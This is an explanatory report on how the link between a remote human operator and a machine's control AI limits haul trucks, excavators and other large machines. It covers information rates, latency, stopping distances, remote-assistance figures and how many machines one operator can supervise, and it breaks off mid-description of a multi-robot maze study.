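# Why the link between a human operator and a machine's control AI can be the bottleneck in controlling a large machine

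## The chain from operator to machine

Large machines such as haul trucks (the giant dump trucks of open-pit mines), underground loaders, drill rigs and process plants can run with nobody at their levers. The operator, the person in charge of the machine, may sit in a control room far away and works through an interface, which is the controls, screens, microphones and software that carry commands out and feedback in. A control AI, which may follow fixed rules or use a learned model, turns each command into machine actions, and a controller, an industrial computer, drives the motors and valves. The machine can act only on what the operator manages to communicate, as the control AI interprets it. A poor link between the operator and the control AI can therefore make a truck perform badly even when its engine, brakes and software are good.

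An operator in a control room is watching a haul truck approach a dump, a heap of waste rock with a steep face. The operator wants the truck to stop short of the edge because the ground there has gone soft. The operator's command passes through seven steps, and part of it can be lost at each.

1. The operator sees the situation, through camera pictures, a map and the truck's position. Soft ground may look just like firm ground on a screen. People who no longer sit in the machine lose the sight, sound, feel and smell of it, as the NSW Resources Regulator warned in *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), and so notice developing problems later. The map may be stale as well. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice, listed a failure to update survey plans among the human errors that can send a machine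 where it should not go.
2. The operator decides. That means noticing the danger, judging how far back is safe, and choosing between a stop and a different dump. Attention may be on another truck. Speakers at a 2004 workshop on military robots, which the National Research Council summarised in *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), warned that managing several robots at once can overload a person and lead to errors.
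3. The operator enters the command. "Stop short of the soft edge" shrinks to whatever the interface accepts: a button, a point on a map, a no-go area, perhaps a sentence. A stop button has no room for the reason. The operator can also select the wrong truck, or misjudge its mode, the state of the machine that decides what a given entry means.
4. The network transmits it. The Western Australian code has a compact list of what can happen here: communications may be lost, degraded, delayed, misdirected or hacked.
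5. The control AI interprets it, working out a stopping point and a speed. If it takes the edge from last week's survey, the truck will stop very precisely in the wrong place. Every bit of the command arrived, and the meaning still went astray.
6. The controller acts, by applying the brakes. Worn brakes or a wet surface can turn a correct order into a skid.
7. The truck reports back. If "stopped" on the screen means only that the truck received a stop command, the operator knows less than the screen suggests. If no report comes, the operator has to guess whether to repeat the command.

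The path that carries information from the machine back to the operator needs as much scrutiny as the one that carries commands out. In *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, WorkSafe Western Australia described a near miss that began when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two autonomous haul trucks stopped, as the protocol for lost communications prescribes. Two operators went out to recover them manually, and as they tried to board, both trucks drove forward. WorkSafe recommended that mines clearly define the states in which people may safely approach such a truck, and make those states recognisable in the field.

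### Four ways of running a machine

How much information must pass along the chain depends on how the operator controls the machine. Under direct control, the operator sits at the machine and controls each motion, like a driver steering and braking a haul truck from the cab. Under teleoperation, the operator still controls each motion, but from a distance. Underground mines use it for loaders to keep operators away from rockfalls. Under supervisory control, the operator gives the machine goals or settings and intervenes occasionally while it runs itself, as in a process plant where the operator sets a temperature and a controller maintains it.

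Remote assistance requires the least from the human, who gives information or advice while the machine keeps control of its own motion. *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* (AutoVision News) describes the typical case, in which a driverless vehicle meets a situation its software cannot interpret, gets guidance from a human assistant, and proceeds on its own. The definition from BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention, so a remote assistant is the wrong person to rely on for a last-second stop at a soft edge.

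Terms vary between authors. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) uses "direct control" for what this report calls teleoperation, in which a person controls each motion from a distance. Between that and supervisory control, it places a range of "shared control", in which the machine corrects or supplements the operator's motions. One truck can also switch between several of these arrangements in a shift. For example, it may run under supervisory control all morning, stop with a fault, and then need someone to steer it from a console or drive it from the cab.

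Supervisory control came out of the space programme. Sheridan recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that experiments by 1965 had shown how badly a time delay disrupts remote manipulation. The lunar probe Surveyor then demonstrated the problem on a real mission. An operator facing a delay tends to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. To let manipulators do complicated work on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* that the distant machine make fast corrections using its own sensors while the human supplied the goals. Delay then slows the assignment of tasks but doesn't disrupt the motion. The Mars rovers work this way because a signal takes minutes to reach them. Sheridan saw a benefit even without delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object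 sometimes requires a faster reaction than a distant person can manage.

According to Nimmo's *What is a supervisory system?* (2007), process plant computers in the early 1970s had little memory and few outputs, but they could change the setpoints (target values) of the separate electronic controllers that regulated the process.

The operator's job changed with the method. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Only intervening looks much like the old work of moving a machine by hand. The operator sends fewer commands, but each one specifies more, which reduces traffic on the link and makes mistakes more serious. For example, a truck given the wrong destination keeps heading there until somebody notices, whereas a steering slip lasts only until the driver's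 next correction.

### What counts as a bottleneck

The National Research Council's workshop summary called interaction with the human controller "a crucial bottleneck for effectiveness", a judgement about military robots that was not based on measurement. Here, "bottleneck" means the part of a chain whose improvement would raise the performance of the whole the most. Identifying it requires a measure of performance and a fair unit of improvement, such as what a given sum of money would buy at each step. The same truck can have one bottleneck when performance is measured in tonnes moved per hour and another when it is measured by the share of stops that end in the right place. Once an engineer has widened the bottleneck, another part of the chain becomes the bottleneck.

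When commands come in a steady stream, the slowest step in the chain is the bottleneck because it limits how many get through. Suppose the network could carry a thousand instructions an hour and the control AI could process sixty, but the operator can assess only twelve situations in that time. Only twelve instructions get through, and a better network adds nothing. For one urgent command, the times of all the steps add up, so saving a second at any step makes the machine respond a second sooner.

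The other rule is that a command succeeds only if every step does. Excellent brakes don't help if the operator selected the wrong truck. Two safeguards may still hold the truck back from the edge. One is an interlock, a rule built into the controller or hardware that blocks an action while a stated condition is unsafe. The other is the machine's fallback, which is what it does by itself when commands stop or cannot be trusted. Even if these keep the truck safe, the operator's command has failed. The consequences of failure also depend on the command. Under the 2015 Western Australian code, mines had to report a moving machine that failed to stop on command, but not a stationary machine that failed to start.

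The link can limit a machine in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The link between operator and machine may carry too little information. At the time of the 2004 workshop, limited bandwidth restricted how much detail a vehicle could send to its operator, and ground vehicles needed more detailed pictures than aircraft did. The operator can also be the bottleneck, when one person doesn't have enough time to make all the decisions that several trucks need.

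A command may arrive too late to be useful. If an operator orders a truck to stop at a point ten metres ahead, the truck may have rolled past that point before the order arrives.

The control AI may also misinterpret a command that arrives complete and on time, and a faster network does not prevent this. One remedy is a read-back, in which the receiver repeats the command as understood before acting on it, but this can add to the delay. Mines already accept such a delay in speech between people. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and Traffic Management at Western Australian Mines* (2026) says that every radio transmission should be acknowledged before anyone carries out the instruction. It also asks supervisors to check that workers have understood, since an acknowledgement alone shows only that somebody heard.

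### Why size matters

These weaknesses also affect a small warehouse robot, but they matter more in a large machine, as stopping distances show. US federal mine rules, in the eCFR's *Safety Devices and Maintenance Requirements*, set the longest distance a vehicle may take to stop in a brake test. At 20 miles an hour, the limit is 89 feet (27 metres) for a vehicle of up to 36,000 pounds and 148 feet (45 metres) for one of over 400,000 pounds. Both limits assume a deceleration of 9.66 feet per second squared and one second for the operator to respond. They differ because the braking system is allowed half a second to respond in the lightest class and 2.5 seconds in the heaviest.

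The arithmetic behind those figures is

distance = speed × (operator's response time + brakes' response time) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

At 20 miles an hour (29.3 feet per second), the heaviest vehicle covers about 103 feet in the 3.5 seconds before full braking begins, which is more than two thirds of its stopping distance. It covers only about 45 feet while braking. The rule describes a driver on the machine, but with a remote link, any delay between the command and the brakes adds to those 3.5 seconds, and each extra second adds another 29 feet (9 metres). The tests take place on generally level, packed, dry ground, so a loaded truck going down a wet ramp would need more room.

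Kinetic energy grows with mass, so at that speed a 400,000-pound truck carries about 7.3 megajoules, some 120 times as much as a 1.5-tonne car. A misread command that would make the car dent a car park barrier can send the truck through a berm, the bank of earth meant to stop it.

Idle time also costs more. A stopped haul truck earns nothing, and on a narrow road it can hold up the trucks behind it. The NSW Resources Regulator noted that slow access to a machine after an incident can add to the financial loss, but gave no figure. A cautious design that halts the truck whenever a command is unclear therefore costs money, and someone will be tempted to let the truck keep going instead.

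Even from the cab, drivers of large mining machines have extensive blind spots that can hide people and objects, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Guidance about traffic management*. Cameras can cover some of these for a remote operator, but then what the operator knows about the machine depends on the same link that carries the commands.

### When the limit lies elsewhere

A fair objection is that machines of this size also get into trouble with no remote link. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's 2022 alert *Truck rolls down dump face after breaching tip head bund* describes a haul truck that backed through a berm at night, rolled over twice and came to rest 26.7 metres below. The berm had deteriorated badly since the supervisor's inspection at the start of the shift. *Haul Truck Roll Over*, an alert from the US federal mine safety agency, MSHA, reports that a dump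 point gave way under a 60-ton truck in October 2024 and the truck overturned. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* concerns a driver who died in 2018 after losing control of a fully loaded truck on a ramp with a grade of 8 to 10 per cent. All three trucks had their drivers aboard. The ground, the maintenance of the berm or the handling of the truck mattered in these accidents, and a better remote link would not have helped.

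Perception can also limit control. At the 2004 workshop, an Army Research Laboratory speaker said that laser ranging had difficulty detecting holes in terrain. Sensors from that period are a poor guide to today's, but a link still cannot pass on the fact that an edge is soft if no sensor registers it. Sheridan, writing in the 1980s about remote manipulators, attributed much of the difficulty to crude grippers, poor depth perception and touch sensors that nobody yet knew how to use well. The control AI may also lack the skill to carry out a clear order, for example if it is told to drive around a rockfall but cannot plan the detour.

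Figures from the same speaker show how hard these causes are to separate. Over 600 kilometres of trials, experimental army vehicles drove themselves for 93 per cent of the distance at one site and 96 per cent at another, but for only about 88 per cent of the time. The 4 to 7 per cent of the distance that needed a human therefore took about 12 per cent of the time. Slow communication with the operator could explain the difference, but so could bad ground at the places where the software needed a human.

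Comparing the remote operator with a capable driver in the cab of the same truck, on the same ground, can help show whether the remote link is the bottleneck. If the driver does no better, the link is unlikely to be the bottleneck. If the driver does much better, the cause could be the link or the truck's sensors, because a driver in the cab has quicker controls and can also feel the ground give, which the sensors may never have picked up. Giving the remote operator the best possible picture and controls, while leaving the truck's sensors unchanged, separates these two causes.

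## Measuring the rate and delay of the link

Counting orders is a poor way to tell whether the operator limits a machine, because one order a minute can leave one person idle and keep another fully busy. Psychologists and interface designers count information instead, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The Transmitter quotes the neuroscientist Markus Meister describing the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. In the standard definition, which *Interactive Inference* (2025) takes from Claude Shannon's information theory, a message with probability p carries

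information = −log₂(p) bits,

so a rare command carries more information than a routine one.

Suppose an operator picks one truck out of 16, one command out of eight, and one square out of 1,024 on a map. If every choice is equally likely, those selections carry 4, 3 and 10 bits, or 17 bits in all. An operator who enters them in 3.4 seconds sends 5 bits a second. If the truck that needs help has already raised an alarm, selecting it carries almost no information, and the total falls to little more than 13 bits. The network packet may be thousands of bits long, including addresses and error checks, but the operator's choices supply only 17 bits of information.

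### Pointing and Fitts's law

Much of an operator's output consists of pointing at trucks, buttons and places on a map. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, predicts how long that takes from the distance to the target and the target's width. In the form that interface researchers now commonly use,

difficulty = log₂(distance ÷ width + 1) bits

movement time = a + b × difficulty.

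The constants a and b come from measurements of people using a particular device. The constant a is the time that doesn't depend on the target, and b is the extra time for each bit of difficulty.

A truck icon 16 millimetres wide and 240 millimetres from the pointer has a difficulty of log₂(240 ÷ 16 + 1), or 4 bits. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit, which are plausible values for a mouse, the movement takes 0.8 seconds and the operator's throughput is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 bits a second. Doubling the icon's width lowers the difficulty to about 3.1 bits and the time to about 0.66 seconds. This saves only about 0.14 seconds, but the larger icon also makes the operator less likely to select the wrong truck.

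The rate depends far more on the device than on the icon. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured both on the same pointing tasks. The mouse gave 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second. Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface (BCI) that turns electrical signals from the user's head into commands, gave 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.4 bits a second, the 4-bit selection above would take ten seconds.

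Fitts measured higher rates, of 10 to 12 bits a second in short bursts, when practised subjects moved their forearms rapidly between small target areas, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Part of the gap from the mouse figures may come from the choice of formula. Fitts used log₂(2 × distance ÷ width), which gives almost a full bit more for the same distant target, so throughput figures are comparable only if they use the same formula.

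### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister include Fitts's tasks in a survey, where they argue that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. They based the estimate on existing laboratory results, competition records and typing speeds. For each, they worked out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that didn't affect the task.

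Their central example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six it would carry if a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on that predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

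Slow fingers could explain the result, so the survey also covers tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, hardly moving, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in almost 18 bits a second. If these figures are a fair guide, faster joysticks and keyboards will soon stop helping, because people can't form decisions much faster than their hands can already express them.

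The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough, however. The survey's table runs from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are reliable only to within a factor of two. The rate also depends on the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second for speech at the level of its sounds and about 13 at the level of its words. The lower figure is probably the relevant one for a spoken order to a truck, since the control AI uses the words and can ignore the accent.

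Critics have mostly objected to what the count leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in a higher number, argues that describing the body's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Zheng and Meister would presumably reply that most of those bits are irrelevant to the person's task.

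Jiang (2026) suggests in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits a second measure only high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next, a reading that fits both sides. On this reading, trained movements, reflexes, touch and the mechanics of the cube supply the remaining detail without adding to the count. Jiang says it is an open empirical question whether the brain also holds a faster stream of plans that never reaches behaviour.

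The dispute matters for machines because different ways of running them use different parts of the body. An operator who picks a destination for a truck is making the kind of choice that Zheng and Meister count. A driver in the cab also responds to a lurch or a slipping wheel before consciously deciding anything, and loses much of that ability at a remote console. The estimate is therefore a reasonable ceiling for supervisory control, but it is much too low as a measure of what a skilled driver loses by moving to a control room.

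### The machine's side of the link

The machine handles far more data than the operator puts out. A high-quality YouTube stream runs at about 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Varga and Haidegger estimate in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that remote driving needs 20 to 80 million bits a second from the vehicle, for several video streams and laser scans. The vehicle's data rate is therefore 2 to 8 million times the operator's estimated output.

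Control loops inside the machine need less data than video does. In such a loop, the controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target, adjusts a valve or motor, and repeats. For example, a controller that reads ten sensors 100 times a second, at 16 bits a reading, takes in 16,000 bits a second. Real machines vary widely, but even this modest rate is more than a thousand times the operator's.

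These ratios are easy to misuse because the video figure counts every bit the network carries, including millions that describe gravel, while the operator's figure counts only choices that matter to the task. The operator needs the full picture because nobody can say in advance which patch of gravel will matter. Cutting the video to match the operator's 10 bits a second would leave the operator unable to see the work. So a link may need high capacity from the machine to the operator but very little in the other direction.

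In theory, a low rate of information can be enough for control. The Data Rate Theorem sets a minimum rate for an unstable system, in which a small error grows unless something corrects it. If the error doubles every half second, the controller needs more than 2 bits a second, because undoing each doubling takes one bit. If the error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time in seconds, the minimum is λ ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44λ, bits a second. The theorem does not cover systems that are already stable, but *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives limits that also apply to some of those.

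The simple form of the theorem, which leaves out delay, implies that a person sending 10 bits a second could stabilize quite an unstable machine. But if each correction takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, an error that doubles every half second grows eightfold in that time, and a higher data rate would not prevent that growth.

### What a delay costs

A haul truck is travelling at 10 metres a second, about 22 miles an hour, when something appears on the road ahead. The video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.25 seconds to reach the truck. Before the truck even begins to respond, it covers

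10 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 15 metres.

The operator's reaction accounts for 10 of those metres and the link for 5. At the braking figures US mine rules allow for the heaviest vehicles, the truck then rolls another 25 metres before full braking begins and takes 17 more to stop. The total is 57 metres, compared with 52 for a driver in the cab with the same reaction time.

In this emergency, halving the link's delay would save 2.5 metres, whereas brakes that responded one second sooner would save 10. An engineer with money for one improvement should look at the brakes first. The link's delay matters more for a light vehicle with quick brakes, and it matters much more if the delay sometimes jumps to two seconds.

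Delay can also make the operator overcorrect when steering. The operator sees the truck drifting left and steers right. The picture shows no effect for half a second, because the command has to travel out and the new image back, so the operator steers further right. Both corrections then arrive, and the truck swings too far. The operator can end up steering the truck from side to side, even though each command was sensible on its own.

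The small moves and pauses that Sheridan described, which researchers now call "move and wait", avoid this instability. In William Ferrell's experiments with remote manipulators in the 1960s, people who worked this way could still do accurate work. It took longer, but the extra time was predictable because the number of moves depended mainly on how much precision the task demanded. In simplified form,

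task time = time spent moving + number of moves × (reaction time + round-trip delay).

Suppose an operator needs eight moves of two seconds each to place an excavator's bucket, and takes half a second to react after each move. With no delay, the job takes 16 + 8 × 0.5 = 20 seconds. A round-trip delay of half a second raises the total to 24 seconds, and a three-second delay raises it to 44. Giving the machine goals, as Ferrell and Sheridan proposed, shortens the job by reducing the number of moves.

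The move-and-wait strategy depends on the machine staying still while the operator waits. An excavator's arm usually does, but a truck travelling at 10 metres a second keeps moving, so its remote driver has to slow down until the distance it covers during the delay is acceptably small.

Delays far shorter than Ferrell's also measurably worsen performance. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people point at targets on a screen while the cursor lagged behind the mouse. At a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64 per cent longer than with almost no lag, and error rates rose by 214 per cent. The lag worsened performance more on difficult targets than on easy ones. A cursor has no weight or hydraulics, so these percentages are not estimates for an excavator, but the experiment suggests that a delay of a quarter of a second can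 matter in continuous manual control.

### The delays that driverless-vehicle companies report

Public figures for working systems became available in 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and the companies' letters add detail on what those staff may do. The latencies below are one-way, in milliseconds.

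| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | Can remote staff move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Gave no figure | Gave no figure | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Report lists none | No |
| Nuro | 200 | Report lists none | No |
| Tesla | Gave no figure | Gave no figure | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Report lists none | Only with a 2 mph tool, so far unused outside training |
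| Zoox | Report lists none | 333 | No |

"No" in the last column means staff can't steer, brake or accelerate. They can still influence where the vehicle goes, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle, which the control AI accepts or rejects. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states this limit most firmly, saying that Aurora's staff give its trucks information and advice and that the design doesn't allow anyone to drive a truck remotely.

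By contrast, according to Tesla's letter, its operators may take direct control, but only after they have exhausted every other option and when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles an hour or less. The software then caps the speed at 10 miles an hour. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward at fixed steering angles to get it out of a lane on a fast road.

Driving slowly is a sensible way to cope with delay. With the 1.5-second delay assumed for the haul truck, a vehicle travels 6.7 metres before it responds at 10 miles an hour, and 1.3 metres at 2 miles an hour. Tesla's latency matters most here because its staff can drive the vehicles remotely, but the company gave the senator no figure.

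Markey's office and Waymo disagree about how much distance matters. The office points out that Waymo's latency from abroad is two-thirds higher than from its American centres, and argues that milliseconds matter when a vehicle is in danger. Waymo replies in its letter that network routes matter more than miles, since two American centres more than 1,000 miles apart have the same latency. It adds that an average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer, including the time the employee spends looking and responding.

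If an answer takes four seconds, say, an extra 100 milliseconds of network delay each way adds 5 per cent. A remote assistant in either Arizona or the Philippines is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo says its vehicles avoid collisions on their own. Delay in remote assistance mostly affects how long a car waiting for advice blocks the road and how out of date the assistant's view is when giving that advice.

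The figures are also hard to compare because Waymo reports a median, May Mobility a usual range, and Zoox a worst case. May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual latency, and no company in the table says how often its link gets that slow, which an engineer needs to know to choose a safe speed. No regulator has set a threshold. Markey's office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

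### Whether people now limit teleoperation more than networks do

Varga and Haidegger argue that engineers have focused too much on the network and too little on the operator. For decades, poor networks held teleoperation back. According to their comparison, 3G often had a delay of more than 300 milliseconds, while 5G typically has a delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds and carries 50 to 300 million bits a second from the machine. They conclude that 5G can meet the needs of most applications under favourable conditions, and that the operator's attention, training and displays now limit performance more than the network does.

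Part of this is persuasive. They cite studies in which experienced operators work faster and make fewer errors than novices despite moderate differences in the network. They also cite evidence that better displays improve results over the same connection, and that extra cameras can add to an operator's load if nobody integrates the pictures. 6G won't stop operators from missing things that are plainly visible on their screens.

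Their own experiment can't establish the comparison, though. Five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire, with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds and no deliberate disturbance to the network. Performance varied strongly with experience, and force feedback generally helped the experienced operators but burdened the novices. These observations were qualitative, and the two researchers leave measurements of workload and speed to future work. More importantly, the network was excellent throughout, so the experiment shows that the operator's experience matters, but not whether it would matter more than the network on an ordinary working day at a mine.

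The argument that the network is no longer the problem looks weakest for driving. Varga and Haidegger's own table lists requirements of less than 100 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and less than 20 in the other direction. None of the typical latencies in the Senate report meets these limits. May Mobility comes closest, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Motional's 80 milliseconds to the vehicle is four times the limit. Those companies built their links for advice, so they had less reason to make them fast, and their figures may include video processing and internet routing as well as the radio connection. But an operator has to work through the whole path, so a fast 5G connection is not enough. The same table also lists "tail latency", meaning the occasional very slow message, as one of today's main bottlenecks in remote driving, which is hard to reconcile with the argument.

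They also argue that once delay falls below what a person can perceive, cutting it further brings no meaningful gain. That may be true for comfort and fine manual control. In an emergency stop, however, every delay adds to the stopping distance, whether or not the operator notices it. At 10 metres a second, a delay of 40 milliseconds adds 40 centimetres, which is a small distance and usually not worth paying to remove.

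Engineers can test the claim on their own machines, without waiting for a better network, by adding 100 milliseconds of delay on a closed course and measuring how much slower or less accurate the work becomes. They can compare that loss with the gain from a better display or a week of training. If the added delay barely changes the results, removing 100 milliseconds would probably help little. If the work becomes much slower or less accurate, the link still limits the machine, regardless of the average delay for 5G. The test should include both novices and experts, since a beginner may struggle with a delay that an expert has learned to anticipate.

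The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. When the connection is good and steady and the work tolerates delay, improving the operator's side is likely to help more than improving the link.

### An AI copilot on a very narrow channel

If the person's output limits the link, the control AI can sometimes compensate by inferring what the person is trying to do. Lee and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured this with a brain-computer interface in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. They used scalp electrodes, which pick up a weak and noisy signal but require no surgery. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment and one was paralysed.

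One piece of software turned the brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. A second, the "copilot", inferred the likely goal and helped move the cursor or arm towards it. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his rate without it. He also used the robot arm to move blocks to chosen places, a task he couldn't complete without the copilot, which used camera images of the table.

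The copilot improved the result without getting any more information from the brain signal, because it could narrow down what the user might want. A cursor task has a set of targets, and a table with a few blocks on it offers only a few sensible moves. Once the software can rule out nearly everything else, a faint indication of direction is enough to settle the choice. Zheng and Meister had similarly suggested that paralysed people who can speak could direct an exoskeleton with a few words if the machine predicted their likely requests.

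The study had only four participants, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how much it would help other people, and a tabletop is far more orderly than a mine. A copilot helps by favouring likely goals, which is a weakness when controlling large machines because an operator's most important command may be an unlikely one. If trucks almost always drive up to the dump's edge, software that infers the rest of a weak or ambiguous command will tend to take the truck to the edge, even when the operator wants it to stop short because the ground has gone soft.

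## Choosing the level of command and the number of machines per operator

An operator who specifies every motion leaves the control AI almost nothing to infer, but has time for only one machine. Stating only the result lets the operator look after several machines, but the operator then depends on the control AI to fill in the rest correctly.

Suppose an excavator has to dig a trench 12 metres long, one metre wide and 1.5 metres deep. If its bucket holds a little under a cubic metre, the job takes about 20 loads, at an assumed 25 seconds each. The counts below are illustrative, but they show roughly how the levels of command differ.

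| Level of command | What the operator enters | Entries for the trench | What the control AI has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick motion | Corrections to the boom, arm, bucket and swing, about one a second | 500 | Almost nothing |
| Waypoints | For each load, where the bucket goes in, comes out and empties | 60 | The path and speed between those points |
| Goal | Two end points, a width, a depth and a place for the soil | 5 | The order of the loads, the slope of the sides, what to do about a boulder |
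| Answers to questions | A reply when the machine asks, for instance, whether an object is a pipe | 2 | All of the above, and when to ask |

The last row understates the work. Somebody still had to specify where the trench should go, probably in a site drawing that the control AI loaded earlier, so the planning office now makes some of the entries the operator would have made. The machine also has to detect when it needs help. If its software mistakes a gas pipe for a tree root, the excavator will keep digging without alerting the operator.

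A goal can be ambiguous even when it looks exact. On sloping ground, "1.5 metres deep" could mean 1.5 metres below the surface at each point, or a level floor 1.5 metres below the surface at one end. An operator using a joystick settles this by looking at the trench, but when the operator gives a goal instead, the control AI settles it, and the operator may find out which meaning it used only when the trench is finished.

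Whether to use the higher level depends on how often the control AI misunderstands the command and how serious the consequences are. If each waypoint takes five seconds, the 60 waypoints take five minutes. If the five entries for the goal take a minute in all, setting the goal saves four minutes. Suppose a misunderstood goal means half an hour of refilling and digging again. Leaving aside mistakes with waypoints, the goal is quicker on average if the control AI misunderstands it less than 4 times in 30, or about 13 per cent of the time. If the mistake cuts a power cable and stops work for 40 hours, that limit falls to one in 600. The same operator might therefore set a goal in an open field but place the bucket point by point next to a marked cable.

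### How many machines one operator can serve

The level of command also determines how long a machine can be left alone. Researchers call the number of machines one person can serve without the machines having to wait the "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper about unmanned aircraft, start from a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for ground robots:

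fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance, including time to work out what is wrong.

If a machine runs for 300 seconds between interactions and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the operator can help ten other machines, one after another, while the first one runs. The operator then gets back to the first machine just as it needs help again. That makes

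300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 machines.

The same formula applies to the excavators. Under joystick control, the neglect time is zero, so the fan-out is one. With waypoints, the operator spends 15 seconds on each load, and the excavator then works alone for 25 seconds. The fan-out is 2.7, so one operator can run two machines. This rises to nine machines if the operator spends a minute setting a goal that then keeps an excavator busy for 500 seconds, and to 26 if the operator only spends ten seconds answering a question after every 250 seconds of work.

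These figures assume that the machines need help at perfectly staggered times and that the operator notices each one at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Adding 30 seconds of waiting to each interaction reduces the operator's apparent capacity in the example by almost half, to 300 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 6 machines.

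The second formula counts every second a machine waits as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable when a machine has stopped and the operator hasn't noticed. But when machines are queueing, the operator spends those seconds helping another machine, so the formula in effect counts them twice. Waiting also grows with the number of machines, so an engineer can't measure it with four and assume it will be the same with ten. If requests come at random and the time each one takes varies just as irregularly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 19 seconds before the operator turns to a machine when there are six machines, and about 64 seconds when there are 11.

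A simpler check is how busy the operator would be. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, seven machines take up 210 of every 330 seconds of the operator's time, or 64 per cent, and eight take up 73 per cent. By that rule, one person should have at most seven machines, although the basic formula gives a limit of 11.

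### What happened when people tried it

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13. The researchers also compared four versions of the scheduling display, with three people using each. One was a text table, another was a timeline, and a third added advice on how to avoid busy periods. In the fourth, most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

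Putting the measured waits into the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Problems the operator had not noticed caused most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Aircraft spent an average of 264 seconds in trouble without the operator realising it, compared with 35 seconds in a queue. The 36 per cent drop came from the most automated display, so taking work away from the operators did not keep them aware of what the aircraft needed.

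The display that gave advice did badly. Its users kept adjusting the schedule to remove busy periods that the software predicted, and meanwhile lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each display, so this is weak evidence that advice is harmful in general, but it is a good reason to test such a feature before assuming that it lets one person handle more machines.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for the best number directly by varying how many robots each operator controlled. Twelve people, most of them students, directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. The operator chose each robot's destination and could change its route. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. After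 eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of robots lost.

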